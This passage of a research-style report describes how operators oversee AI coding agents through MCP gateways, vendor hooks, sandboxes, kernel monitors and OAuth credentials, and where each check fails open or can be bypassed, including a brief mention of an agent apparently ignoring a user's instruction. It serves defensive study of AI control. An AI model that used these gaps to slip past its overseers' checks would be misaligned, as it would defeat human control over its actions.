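The earlier figures come from Digital Applied (2026) and the later ones from Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) and the release announcement. Both July figures appeared on the same day. The announcement counts only the main SDKs, and the other sources don't explain their methods, so part of the jump after April may come from the sources counting different things.

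Download counts also overstate the number of users, because companies often rebuild their software automatically and may download the same library each time. A figure from the monitoring company Honeycomb is closer to actual use. Its director of AI strategy says in the release announcement that agents make nearly 20% of the interactive queries on its service each month. Honeycomb reported this figure about itself, and its customers are probably more technical than most companies' customers.

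None of this shows how many public servers require a login. MCP only recommends authentication, so a server without it can still comply. Jaiswal writes that many early servers had no authentication, but that many of those ran on the user's own computer, where the risk is smaller.

Researchers could measure this much as they did for OPC UA, by finding public servers and requesting each one's tool list without credentials. But counting every server that returns a list as open could exaggerate the danger. MCP allows the list to depend on the caller's permissions, so a server might list two harmless tools for anyone and require a login to see the rest. A server could also list all its tools for anyone but reject unauthenticated calls. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to call some tools, which could change data on somebody else's system.

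### Delegation through Agent2Agent

MCP connects an agent to tools. Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google introduced in April 2025, lets one agent give work to another, possibly at a different company. An agent publishes a card that describes its skills and how to authenticate. Another agent sends it a message, tracks the task and receives the results.

Suppose the agent at example.com asks a travel company's agent to book a hotel for under $200. A gateway between them could see that request, status reports such as "working" or "input required", and the final booking. It wouldn't see the second agent search for hotels, email them or pay, because Agent2Agent doesn't require agents to reveal their tools or internal steps. If the first agent had booked the room itself through MCP, the gateway could have checked each tool call.

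The company can still refuse to delegate to certain agents and remove personal data from the request. But the price limit may appear only in the text of a message, whereas a tool call would normally have a field for it. Once the other agent accepts the task, the limit holds only if that agent follows it or its own operator enforces it.

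## What can an overseer see and stop through hooks in the agent's own program?

A coding agent does much of its work with built-in tools that read files, edit them and run shell commands. This work doesn't pass through an MCP gateway, but operators can check it with hooks, which run the operator's code inside the agent program. Hooks have three weaknesses: the vendor decides which actions they cover, they often run on a computer the user controls, and many let an action through when the check breaks.

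### One shell command

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to clean up a project, and the model decides to delete the folder `/tmp/build`. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* follows this command through a hook:

1. The model writes a call to the Bash tool with the command `rm -rf /tmp/build`.
2. Claude Code looks for hooks that apply before a Bash call.
3. It starts the operator's script and sends it a description of the call.
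4. The script replies, and Claude Code runs, changes or blocks the command.

Leaving out a few fields, the script receives:

```json
{
  "session_id": "abc123",
  "cwd": "/home/user/my-project",
  "permission_mode": "default",
  "hook_event_name": "PreToolUse",
  "tool_name": "Bash",
  "tool_input": {"command": "rm -rf /tmp/build"}
}
```

Here `cwd` is the working directory, the folder the agent is working in. Anthropic's sample script finds `rm -rf` in the command and replies:

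```json
{
  "hookSpecificOutput": {
    "hookEventName": "PreToolUse",
    "permissionDecision": "deny",
    "permissionDecisionReason": "Destructive command blocked by hook"
  }
}
```

Claude Code blocks the command and gives the model the reason. The script could instead return a different command, such as one that moves the folder to a backup. If the script exits with code 0 and prints nothing, the call continues to the ordinary permission checks, which may still require the user's approval.

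A script can also block the command by exiting with code 2, even if it has printed "allow". Exiting with code 1 doesn't block the command by default.

The exit code that blocks an action is easy to get wrong. Vaughan (2026) wrote in *Policy-as-Code for Coding Agents* that any code except 0 blocks an action in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Vaughan's later comparison, *The Agent Hook Convergence*, lists only code 2 as blocking. An operator who followed the first article could write a script that detects violations but doesn't stop them.

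### What hooks see that a gateway does not

Hooks can receive the user's prompt and the working directory, as well as calls to built-in tools. A company could therefore allow a command in a test folder and refuse it elsewhere.

Some products give hooks even more information. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, sends a hook the full contents of a file before the agent reads it, according to Cursor's *Hooks*. A script could then stop the agent from reading any file that contains customer records, whatever the file is called. Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, has a hook that can inspect and change each request to the model. This hook receives only text, according to Google's *Hooks reference*, so a script couldn't detect a customer's details in a screenshot.

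Hooks also make it easier to enforce the rule "send no external email after reading a customer file". MCP no longer has a session identifier, but hooks in all four products receive one for the session or conversation. One script can record that the agent has read a customer file in session `abc123`, and another can refuse external email for the rest of that session. In Codex, hooks for subagents (agents that the main agent starts) receive the parent's session identifier, so the rule can still apply if a subagent tries to send the email.

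The scripts should keep their own record of what the agent has read. Claude Code gives them the location of the conversation transcript, but Anthropic warns that the transcript may not yet include the latest messages.

The rule still works only if a hook detects the agent reading the file. A developer known as serpro69 found in *codex hook enforcement gap* that Codex's hooks could not intercept its file-reading tool, and accepted the limitation.

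### Four products compared

The table compares the vendors' documentation. The Codex column follows OpenAI's *Hooks* as of May 2026, and some details may have changed since.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of events | 33 | 10 | 21 | 11 |
| Main things a hook can block | Prompts and tool calls | Prompts, file edits, MCP calls and simple shell commands | Prompts, tool calls, file reads and new subagents | Prompts, tool calls, requests to the model and its replies |
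| If the script crashes | The call continues, unless the operator sets `onFailure` to "block" | Not stated | The call continues, unless the operator sets `failClosed` | The call continues |
| If the script takes too long | The same | Not stated | The same | Not stated |
| Default time limit before a tool call | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | Not stated | 1 minute |
| Can a company stop users from turning its hooks off? | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Not clearly |

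The number of events is a poor measure of control, because many events only report what has happened. Claude Code and Cursor also have background hooks and observe-only hooks, which can keep a record but can't stop anything.

### When the check itself fails

By default, a hook script that hangs in Claude Code can delay a command for ten minutes and then fail to stop it. In Gemini CLI, a hook script must print only its JSON reply. If it also prints a debugging message, Gemini CLI can't parse the refusal and allows the action, according to Google's *Gemini CLI hooks*.

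A setting that blocks on failure, such as Cursor's `failClosed`, doesn't catch every fault. In *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user's script refused commands in a manual test but allowed them in real use. On Windows, Cursor was adding an invisible character to the start of the input, so the script couldn't read the input and its error handling returned "allow". Cursor treated this as a successful run, so `failClosed` didn't block the commands.

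Other software on the computer can also change what happens when a hook fails. On Windows machines without Git Bash, some failed Claude Code hooks block the call by default. If someone later installs Git for Windows, the same failure can let the call through. An operator who needs a failed hook to block the call should therefore set `onFailure` explicitly.

### Who can turn a hook off?

In Claude Code, an administrator can install managed hooks that users can't disable, and can also block most other hooks. OpenAI's Codex offers similar managed hooks, but users can disable the whole hooks feature locally unless the administrator locks it on. The company using Codex also has to install and update the hook scripts itself. GitHub's Copilot, another coding agent, has policy hooks that users can't turn off with the ordinary setting, according to GitHub's *hooks reference*.

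Google's documentation for Gemini CLI is less clear. The program has a command that disables all hooks, but Google's overview doesn't say whether this includes an administrator's hooks. The overview also ranks a project's settings above the system's, whereas Google's *Gemini CLI for the enterprise* ranks the system's overrides highest. The enterprise guide acknowledges that a user could make the program load different settings, and suggests a script that makes this harder. Google's *Enterprise Admin Controls* recommends enforcing policy through a separate set of controls that users can't override on their own machines.

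Hooks can themselves be dangerous, because they run with the user's permissions and a downloaded project may contain a malicious one. Codex therefore skips a new or changed hook until the user has reviewed it. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Async Hooks and MCP Tool Hooks in Codex CLI v0.148.0* that a change to the script a hook runs also triggers a new review.

This protection can weaken a company's own checks. If a company distributes a security hook with its project files and later fixes a mistake in it, the hook stops running for each developer until they approve the new version. Managed hooks avoid this problem because Codex trusts them automatically.

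Even a managed hook covers only the program it belongs to. It can't check commands run by an agent that the company hasn't configured, or commands that a person types directly.

### How one company's format spread

By July 2025, Anthropic was documenting exit code 2 as the way for a Claude Code hook to block an action. Cursor 1.7 introduced its own hooks in beta, with six events (Chacon, *Deep Dive into the new Cursor Hooks*). Codex followed in March 2026 with three experimental events (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Hooks Deep Dive*), which could block a prompt but not a tool call. Codex hooks became generally available on 14 May, and further releases that month brought the number of events to ten (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Hooks After GA*). All ten event names also appear in Claude Code's current list.

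In a comparison of coding agents, Vaughan argues that five reached nearly the same design independently because there are few workable ways to control an agent. That may explain why they all run a check before a tool call, but it doesn't explain shared details such as using exit code 2 to block the call, since many other numbers would have worked as well.

The vendors' documentation suggests they made their hooks compatible with Claude Code's on purpose. Cursor can load Claude Code's hooks and, according to its documentation, treats exit code 2 as a block to match Claude Code. Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI all provide some settings under names that begin with `CLAUDE_` so that existing scripts keep working. Copilot's `disableAllHooks` setting has the same name as Claude Code's.

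This is the network effect David described with QWERTY. A new product becomes more useful if it can run scripts people have already written, so Anthropic's early choices now affect products it doesn't control. The pattern has spread beyond these five products. Mistral's *Hooks* describes scripts that can block or rewrite tool calls in Mistral's coding agent.

### Can one rule work in every product?

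A simple refusal is fairly portable. The four products differ more in their names for things and in what they do with other replies:

| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event before a tool call | `PreToolUse` | `PreToolUse` | `preToolUse` | `BeforeTool` |
| Name of the shell tool | `Bash` or `PowerShell` | `Bash` | `Shell` | `run_shell_command` |
| Field for a refusal | `permissionDecision` | `permissionDecision` | `permission` | `decision` |
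| Exit code 2 | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| Reply "ask" at this event | Normally asks the user | Reports an error and continues the call | Accepts the reply but doesn't enforce it | Not a listed reply |

In Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, a script can read `tool_input.command` and exit with code 2 to refuse the command. The operator mainly has to register the script under the right names for each program. Agentic Software Engineering, an online guide, sets up the same rule against `rm -rf` for all three.

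A rule that asks for human approval is much less portable. If a script returns "ask" for a risky command, Claude Code refers it to a person, but the May version of Codex can let the command go ahead without approval. Cursor supports "ask" only in its separate events for shell commands and MCP calls. Claude Code also supports hooks that have an AI model judge an action, but the May version of Codex reads these hooks from the settings file and skips them.

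The products also handle conflicts between hooks differently. In Claude Code, a refusal from any hook overrides an "allow". In Cursor, the hook from the higher-ranking source takes precedence, so a company-wide hook that returns "allow" could apparently override a refusal from a project's hook.

Translation software can hide some of these differences. pivanov's *Cursor Adapter* converts Cursor's event for shell commands into `PreToolUse` with the tool name `Bash`. A script can then pass the request to a policy engine such as OPA or Cedar, but the product still has to support the reply.

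In mid-2026, Vaughan found no shared specification for hooks, and MCP's proposed interceptors would not provide one.

### Vendors' warnings and changes in coverage

Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* describes hooks as a source of "deterministic control" because the program runs them whether or not the model chooses to. This is an advantage over an instruction in the prompt, which the model may ignore or lose, as OpenClaw apparently did with Yue's instruction. But a hook doesn't necessarily catch every relevant action.

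Anthropic warns that one of the filters that decide when a hook runs is best-effort, and recommends Claude Code's permission system for firm rules. OpenAI calls Codex's `PreToolUse` hook "a guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary", because the agent can often do the same work with another tool. A copy of Google's enterprise guide published by Mintlify says the measures it describes are not "a foolproof security boundary" against a determined user with enough privileges.

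Coverage also changes with the software. According to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Hooks Graduate to Stable* (2026), Codex's tool hooks at first missed file edits and MCP calls, and version 0.124 added both in April 2026. An update can also remove protection. From version 2.1.105 until a fix in 2.1.284, Claude Code ignored one documented form of refusal when an MCP server requested information from the user. A company script that relied on this refusal would have stopped blocking those requests, even though the script itself had not changed.

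The same rule can work on a developer's computer but not in the cloud. Cursor's cloud agents sometimes begin with a few read-only turns, during which no hooks run. They also don't support the event specific to MCP calls, although the general event before a tool call does run once the agent can write files. Companies therefore need to test their rules everywhere an agent runs, and again after updates.

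### Guardrails in development kits

A company can also build its own agent with a software development kit (SDK) and put checks directly in the code. Anthropic's Agent SDK lets developers register a function as a hook. If a function that runs before a tool call times out, the SDK blocks the call, whereas a script hook in Claude Code lets the call continue by default. For checks on prompts, Anthropic explains that the function must not fail open because it may be enforcing a policy, but a script could be enforcing one too.

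If the company runs the agent on its own servers, users have less opportunity to remove these checks. But the company's developers have to include them in every agent they build.

OpenAI's governance guide uses the term "guardrails" for checks on an agent's inputs and outputs. Vaughan compares the output checks with Codex hooks that run after a tool call, and points out that these hooks can't undo a completed command. Output checks are more useful for text that hasn't reached the user yet. In FORGE's tests, for example, the remaining successful attacks worked through the agent's final reply, which an output check could have examined.

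### How often do operators use hooks and approvals?

The vendors' hook documentation doesn't include figures on how many operators use hooks or how often people approve an agent's requests. Cursor lists eight partners that have built on its hooks, which shows some commercial interest. Feldstein, Scherr and McPeak describe how one of them, Endor Labs, scans software packages before an agent installs them. OpenAI (2026) includes human approval among the controls on its own coding agents, but neither this nor Cursor's partner list shows how common these checks are.

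Companies could use hooks to collect some of this data themselves. In Claude Code, one event occurs when the program is about to ask for permission, and others occur after a tool call succeeds or fails. If 1,000 requests led to 970 calls that ran, the approval rate would be about 97%. The permission event doesn't include the call's identifier, so a company would have to match each request to its call by session, time and command.

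A 97% approval rate could mean that nearly all the requests were reasonable, or that employees approved them without reading. A company could find out which by mixing in harmless test requests that employees should refuse and counting how many they approve.

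## What can sandboxes, network limits and credentials stop?

Even an attentive employee can refuse only the actions that the agent program submits for approval. If an agent starts a script, the script may open files and contact other computers without approval. Operators can run the script in a sandbox, which restricts the files, networks and system functions it can reach. The services it contacts can also refuse any request without a valid credential, such as a password or an access token.

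### Actions outside the tool protocol

Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, lists shell commands, local files, direct web requests and database connections among the things a protocol gateway does not cover. What an overseer sees depends on how the agent acts:

| How the agent acts | What a check in the agent program sees | What an MCP gateway sees |
|---|---|---|
| Calls an MCP tool | The tool's name and arguments | The same |
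| Runs a shell command | The text of the command | Nothing |
| Runs a script that contacts a website or database | The command that starts the script | Nothing |
| Clicks a button on a screen | Often just the position of the click | Nothing |
| Writes a program that calls several services | The program's code | Only the calls sent through the gateway |

Clicks are especially hard to judge, because the same position can mean "send" on one page and "cancel" on the next. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes two approaches. VeriSafe Agent checks a click's expected effect against written rules, while ceLLMate checks the web requests the browser sends.

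### Running code in place of separate tool calls

Programs that call several services are becoming more common because they save money. In November 2025, Anthropic described an agent that copies a meeting transcript from Google Drive into a Salesforce record. With separate tool calls, the model reads the whole transcript and writes it out again, which could add 50,000 tokens (the units of text that models process) for a two-hour meeting. The agent can instead write a short program that fetches the transcript and attaches it to the record. Because the agent also loads only the tool definitions it needs, token use in Anthropic's example falls from 150,000 to 2,000.

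If the program reaches Google Drive and Salesforce through an MCP gateway, the gateway can still inspect both calls. Other designs give it less to inspect. Red Hat's *Code execution with MCP* (2026) replaces an agent's separate tools with a single one, `run_python`, and reports 53% less token overhead on identical tasks. A gateway in front of that server receives one call with a program as its argument, so a rule about `send_email` would not match it.

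An overseer can inspect the code before it runs. The system in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) scans the code for calls to sensitive tools and pauses for approval if it finds one. But suppose the code contains this loop:

```python
for customer in load_customers():
    send_email(customer.email, price_list)
```

The person approving the program can tell that it will send email, but not to whom or how many times, because those details are determined only when it runs.

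FORGE, the monitor from the airline tests, checks such actions as they happen. Palumbo and colleagues wrap the functions that two common Python libraries use to make web requests, so each request goes through the same policy check as a tool call. The check receives the request's actual destination, but it covers only wrapped libraries.

Running code can also protect data, because the model sees only what the program prints, perhaps 5 rows of a 10,000-row spreadsheet. Anthropic says the software can also replace customers' email addresses with placeholders before the model sees them, then restore the real ones in the next tool call. The change that makes a company's approvals less informative could therefore also improve privacy.

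### MCP or the command line?

Some developers want to skip MCP and let agents use ordinary command-line programs. Zechner (2025) complained that many MCP servers fill the model's input with unnecessary text, and that GitHub's server repeats what its command-line program already does. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, also argued for the command line in a February 2026 interview reported in Nordic APIs' *MCP vs. CLI*.

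Published estimates of MCP's extra cost ranged from about 3 to 35 times. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven agent programs and five models. Each agent had to find an issue in a GitHub repository, make a branch, apply a patch, commit it, open a pull request and count some files. The researchers then inspected the repository rather than rely on the agent's report.

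Across 13 matched pairs of runs, MCP cost between 0.43 and 29 times as much as the command line. The choice of agent program had a more consistent effect. Five of the programs cost 5 to 28 times as much as the two minimal ones without MCP support, even when none had an MCP server attached. Runs failed equally often with both interfaces, but failed runs accounted for 12.9% of MCP spending and 2.2% of command-line spending. The runs covered a single task, and models know GitHub's command-line program well, so results may differ for a company's internal software.

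An agent can do much more in a real shell than with a set of MCP tools. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (Shi, Pang and Li, 2026) removed that difference by offering the same actions both as MCP tools and as a fixed set of commands, but performance still differed. On household tasks, Qwen3-14B scored 20.1% with MCP and 56.7% with commands, while on shopping tasks it scored 64.4% with MCP and 59.5% with commands. An interface can therefore affect what an agent does even when it adds no restrictions.

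*MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) compares the two on 14 criteria and favors the command line for setup, speed and cost, and MCP for security, governance and scale. Within a company, the people who pay for tokens may therefore disagree with the people who write the rules about which interface to use.

Alier Forment and colleagues found that agents often ignored the interface they were assigned, so for the MCP runs the researchers gave GitHub credentials to the MCP server and none to the agent's shell. An agent could still start GitHub's command-line program, but GitHub would refuse its requests.

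### Sandboxes and system calls

A program must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or contact another computer. It does this with a request known as a system call. This applies to a script the agent just wrote as much as to a commercial product, so the kernel can block nearly anything that programs try to do to files and networks on that computer.

Sandboxes differ in how much they separate a program from the kernel. Anthropic's documentation compares four types:

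| Sandbox | How it separates the program | Strength | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox runtime | Operating system restrictions on the program | Good | Very low |
| Container, such as Docker | A separate view of files and processes, with a shared kernel | Depends on setup | Low |
| gVisor | A second kernel that handles most requests | Excellent if set up correctly | Medium to high |
| Virtual machine | Its own kernel on simulated hardware | Excellent if set up correctly | High |

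Strong isolation also limits what an agent can usefully do. On claude.ai, Claude runs code in a gVisor container whose files last for one session. The code can do little damage there, but it also can't reach the user's own files or keep a workspace between sessions. A coding agent that edits a developer's project needs at least some of that access.

A sandbox can also limit network connections to a list of permitted addresses. A company could allow its own mail service and block everything else. This would stop a script from using another mail service, but it wouldn't enforce the rule against emailing outsiders, because messages to Ana at rival.com and to a colleague both go to the company's mail service, usually over an encrypted connection. The mail service or a gateway that can read the message has to check the recipient.

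### ClawLess

*ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for confining agents such as OpenClaw and Claude Code. It assumes the worst case, in which an agent can carry out sophisticated attacks and something it reads online will eventually turn it malicious, so the design's rules can't depend on the agent's cooperation.

The design has three levels of trust. The monitor has the most, the agent has less, and a separate sandbox for scripts has the least. No level may have a permission that the level above it lacks. The permissions are:

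- **Read, Write and Append** cover the contents of a file or connection. Append lets a program add to a file without overwriting it.
- **Visible** lets the agent refer to something without reading it. Lu and colleagues use it for credentials, so the agent can ask for a password to be used but never learns it.
- **NoExecute** forbids running a file. It counts as a permission because running unknown code endangers whoever runs it, so the more trusted levels should do less of it. The agent has NoExecute for every file, and scripts run only in the inner sandbox.

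ClawLess can also change permissions according to what the agent has done. Its main example is close to the rule against sending after reading:

Read ∈ P(file, Agent, t) ⇒ □ ¬(Write ∈ P(connection, Agent))

P stands for the agent's permissions, and □ means "from then on". Once the agent reads a sensitive file at time t, it loses permission to write to an outgoing connection. Without a rule that depends on time, the company would have to ban either the file or the connection from the start.

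Because the monitor works on system calls, it could detect the file read even if a script did it, unlike the monitor in the thousand-emails example. But the rule would block harmless messages too. If the agent uses a model on another company's servers, the operator would also have to exempt the connection to those servers, or the agent would stop working after reading its first sensitive file.

ClawLess turns these rules into checks in several steps:

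1. The developer writes a configuration, and a program called a solver checks it against the policies. It would report a configuration that let the agent run scripts outside the inner sandbox, for example.
2. A compiler translates each permission into system calls. This is complicated because Linux often has several calls for one purpose. One call, `sendfile`, copies data directly from a file to a connection, so it needs permission to read the first and write to the second.
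3. Small programs inside the kernel examine each system call as it begins. For a read, the check looks up which file the agent wants and compares it with the policy.
4. An operator can replace a check while the system is running.

Lu and colleagues call their policies "formally verified", but the solver checks only the configuration. It doesn't prove that the compiler has included every relevant system call or that the monitor's code is correct. They also assume that gVisor and the hardware have no vulnerabilities, though they concede that no such software or hardware exists.

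The paper reports no measured results, so it doesn't show how much ClawLess slows an agent down, how many attacks it stops or how much ordinary work it prevents. It shows where the check runs but not how the monitor stops a call that fails it. The paper is therefore a useful account of what checks on system calls could express, but not evidence that they work well in practice.

### Coverage and purpose

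Nearly every file and network operation goes through the kernel, but system calls don't show what the operations are for. When an agent emails Ana, they show a program opening a connection and writing encrypted data. A more complete record of system calls doesn't overcome this visibility limit, because it still doesn't contain Ana's address. A `send_email` tool call includes the recipient and the text, but only for emails the agent sends with that tool.

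Ordinary software deals with this by dividing the work between layers. In an example from *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), the operating system decides which folders a web browser may write to, and the browser decides which cookies to send to each website. Agents have no comparable layers between a broad instruction and a low-level action.

Some researchers have tried to connect the two views. *AgentSight* (2025) combines the messages between an agent and its model with a record of system calls, so an investigator can compare what the agent was trying to do with what happened on the computer. *AgentKernel* (2026) also aims to prevent harm. It gives the kernel a list of permitted operations before a tool runs, based on which agent is acting, where that agent's input came from and what the tool has declared it needs. The list also applies to any program the tool starts. An email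 tool could be allowed to contact the mail service but not to open the folder of customer files, though the kernel still couldn't check what the tool writes to the mail service.

Errico's AARM, a proposed specification for systems that control agents' actions, compares four places to put a check:

| | Protocol gateway | Code inside the agent | Kernel monitor | Hooks in a vendor's hosted agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
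| What the company must control | The network | The agent's code | The computer | Only its own policy |
| What it covers | Tools reached through the gateway | Tools called through the modified code | System calls by monitored programs | Whatever the vendor includes |
| Knowledge of purpose | The call and its arguments, with limited context | The call, the user's request and the conversation | Very little | Whatever the vendor shares |
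| Resistance to bypass | High | Medium | Very high | Depends on the vendor |
| Works if the vendor hosts the agent | No | No | No | Yes |

The ratings are Errico's judgments, not test results. The "high" rating for gateways applies only if all tool traffic has to go through the gateway, so it doesn't cover shell commands and direct connections that bypass it.

AARM separates actions that are always forbidden from those that are allowed or forbidden depending on context. A kernel monitor is suited to blocking the first kind, such as contacting a known malicious address. It can't tell whether the user asked for some records to be deleted, so AARM doesn't accept a kernel monitor as sufficient by itself and recommends using one as a backstop behind a gateway or a check in the agent's code.

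Parts of the specification need more work. One passage forbids any mode that fails open, but another allows checks in the agent's code to fail open, though it recommends against it. The specification's gateway also groups actions by a session identifier that MCP removed in July 2026.

### Following an MCP authorization

A credential works differently from all these checks because the service enforces it. A mail service that requires a valid token refuses a request without one, whether the request comes from an MCP client, a shell command or a script. The company doesn't have to find every route the agent might take, as long as the agent can't get the token some other way.

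MCP bases its system on OAuth, a standard that lets a program use an account without learning the user's password. Suppose the user at example.com wants the agent to email Ana through a mail server on the network. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out these steps:

1. The client sends the mail server a request without a token. The server refuses it with the status code 401 and can name the permission it requires, known as a scope. Here it might be `mail:send`.
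2. The client looks up which authorization server issues tokens for the mail server, and records that server's identity.
3. The client opens a browser page where the user logs in and approves the access. The request names the mail server as the only place where the token will be valid.
4. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a temporary code.
5. The client exchanges the code for an access token. It also has to present a secret that it created in step 3, so a thief who has only the code can't use it.
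6. The client sends the token with every request, and the mail server checks that it is valid and meant for that server.

If the mail server needs another company's service to deliver the message, it must get a separate token. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the server from passing on the token it received from the client. If it did, every service that received the token could act as the user.

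Scopes are usually broad. A token with `mail:send` normally allows email to outside addresses as well as to colleagues. But an MCP server can base the scopes it requires on a request's arguments, so the mail server could require an extra `mail:external` scope for outside addresses. If the token lacked that scope, the server would reply with status 403, and the client could ask the user for more access. The MCP specification recommends that the client request its earlier scopes again along with the new one, so a token can come to allow more actions as a task goes on.

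All of this is optional in MCP. A server that runs on the user's computer normally takes its credentials from the settings it starts with, so a sandbox has to keep the agent from reading them.

#### Checking who issued the reply

An agent may use many MCP servers with different authorization servers. A malicious authorization server might try to trick the client into handing over an authorization code that a legitimate one issued. Since July 2026, a client must therefore compare the issuer named in step 4 with the one it recorded in step 2, and stop if they differ.

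If an authorization server has announced that it names itself in its replies, the client must reject a reply without the name. If the server has made no such announcement and gives no name, the client proceeds without the check. MCP's maintainers expect to make the name compulsory in a later version. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) adds that a client's own credentials now stay tied to the authorization server that issued them. Tabata notes that none of these ideas are new to OAuth but they matter more when one client deals with many organizations.

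### Company-managed authorization

In the standard process, each employee approves each server separately. The company has no central record of these approvals, and employees may connect personal accounts by mistake. The Agentic AI Foundation also warns of "consent fatigue", in which people approve repeated requests without reading them.

Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an extension to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) declared stable in June 2026, lets a company decide which servers its employees can use. According to the protocol's announcement, an employee logs in once through the company's identity provider, the service that manages staff accounts. If company policy allows that employee to use the mail server, the provider gives the client a signed statement of who the employee is. The client exchanges this statement for an access token, and the employee never sees a separate approval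 page.

The company can grant access by job or department and withdraw it when someone leaves. It also gets a single record of who received access to which server. That record doesn't show each email, so the company still needs logs from the gateway or the mail server. Because nobody has to approve each connection, an administrator's mistake can give a whole department access to the wrong server.

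Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension. Anthropic and Visual Studio Code added it to their clients, and Asana, Atlassian, Figma and others added it to their servers. The extension is never active by default, so a company has to turn it on and check that each of its products supports it.

### Narrower rights for sub-agents

Suppose the main agent may read customer files and send email, and it starts a second agent to summarize one file. If the main agent hands over its own token, the second agent can send email too. Zhou and Zhang describe research systems that avoid this with tokens that can only lose permissions. The main agent could add limits such as "read this file only" and "expires in ten minutes". The second agent could add more limits before passing the token on, but couldn't remove any.

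This guarantees that rights don't grow along the chain, but the initial rights may still be too broad, especially when an AI model chooses them. If the model misinterprets the task, it could grant access to every customer file, and the token would allow that access.

Another approach keeps credentials away from agents. In a system called SUDP, the user approves a standardized description of an operation, and a separate program holds the credential and carries out only that operation. Such a program would give ClawLess's Visible permission a practical use, because something other than the agent has to present the password.

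### Expiry and revocation

MCP recommends short-lived access tokens so that a stolen one soon becomes useless. A client can use a second credential, called a refresh token, to get new access tokens without asking the user again. If the client can't keep a secret of its own, as is the case for many desktop applications, the authorization server must replace the refresh token after each use.

Token expiry limits the damage but may not stop it immediately. Suppose a token lasts an hour from 10:00 and an administrator removes the employee's access at 10:05. A mail server that checks only the token's signature and expiry time would accept it for another 55 minutes. The mail server could check each request with the authorization server, but this adds a delay and makes it depend on another system.

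Work can also outlast the permission for it. Zhou and Zhang give the examples of a queued message, a saved copy of a document, and a second agent that continues after the first has changed its plan. Revoking a token doesn't recall any of these. To stop the queued message, the mail server would have to check the permission again just before sending it.

When several agents share a helper, the company also has to decide what revoking a grant should do. In VERA, another design in the survey, the helper keeps its access as long as at least one independent grant remains valid. If two departments use the same search agent and one withdraws its grant, the other's work can continue. An administrator who wants to stop the search agent completely has to find and revoke both grants.

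### Agents with no user present

The standard process requires a person with a browser, so it doesn't work for an agent that runs on a server overnight. MCP has an extension that lets the client prove its own identity and receive a token without a user. According to Zuplo, the extension is still a draft, and no client on MCP's list of supported extensions implements it. Developers can use it in agents they write themselves.

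A token that identifies only the agent leaves out the person it is working for. If one agent sends email for 50 employees, the mail server can't use the token to apply different limits to each of them, and its log may not show who requested a message. *AI-Auth* (2026), a draft submitted to the internet's standards process, would require systems to preserve the user's identity, consider it in each decision and record it. It would also give each agent its own identity.

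The Model Context Protocol roadmap that followed the July release makes this a priority. Its plans include standard identities for agents that run in the cloud, a way to act for an absent user, and narrower authority for sub-agents. The roadmap presents the identities as a replacement for "pasted API keys and long-lived tokens". The maintainers also want to finish Demonstrating Proof of Possession. An ordinary token works for anyone who holds it, but this method also requires the client to prove that it has a matching secret key.

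## Who decides what these agent interfaces contain?

Eight people vote on changes to MCP, and at least six of them work for companies that sell AI models, agents or cloud services. Anyone can propose a change, but two Anthropic employees can veto any decision. Each vendor sets the hook format for its own agent program, with no shared process.

### From Anthropic to a foundation

MCP started as an internal project at Anthropic, which released it as open source in November 2024. In July 2025, the project adopted formal rules for changing the specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025). By the end of 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Cursor all supported MCP.

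On 9 December 2025 the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit whose projects include Kubernetes, announced a new body to take over MCP (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). This is the Agentic AI Foundation. Companies pay to join it, and the amount determines their role. The fees below are for companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's membership page:

| Membership | Fee | Role |
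|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | A guaranteed seat on the Governing Board |
| Gold | $200,000 | Can nominate people for shared, elected board seats |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on staff numbers | Can nominate people for committees |
| Associate (approved nonprofits, universities and government bodies) | Free | No vote or board seat |

At the launch, all eight Platinum places went to AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each company also has a seat on the Technical Committee, which reviews projects that apply to join.

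None of these memberships includes a vote on MCP's specification, whereas AUTOSAR's Core Partners set its roadmap. Under MCP's rules, only its Lead Maintainers can propose a change to MCP's governance. Two-thirds of the Core Maintainers must then approve it, and so must LF Projects, the Linux Foundation company that is MCP's legal home. The board's chair, David Nalley of AWS, however, describes the board as setting "the governance structure for the projects under its care" (Nalley, 2026, *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*).

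The transfer therefore changed who holds the project more than who runs it. MCP co-creator David Soria Parra said in April 2026 that "little has actually changed" in the project's governance, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026). Soria Parra added that the foundation had brought the maintainers more direct feedback from companies using MCP.

### The eight maintainers

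The Model Context Protocol's governance page names the people who make the final decisions but not their employers. Announcements by the project and the foundation identify the employers of six:

| Name | Role | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| David Soria Parra | Lead Maintainer | Anthropic |
| Den Delimarsky | Lead Maintainer | Anthropic |
| Paul Carleton | Core Maintainer | Anthropic |
| Clare Liguori | Core Maintainer | AWS |
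| Caitie McCaffrey | Core Maintainer | Microsoft |
| Nick Cooper | Core Maintainer | OpenAI |
| Peter Alexander | Core Maintainer | Not given |
| Kurtis Van Gent | Core Maintainer | Not given |

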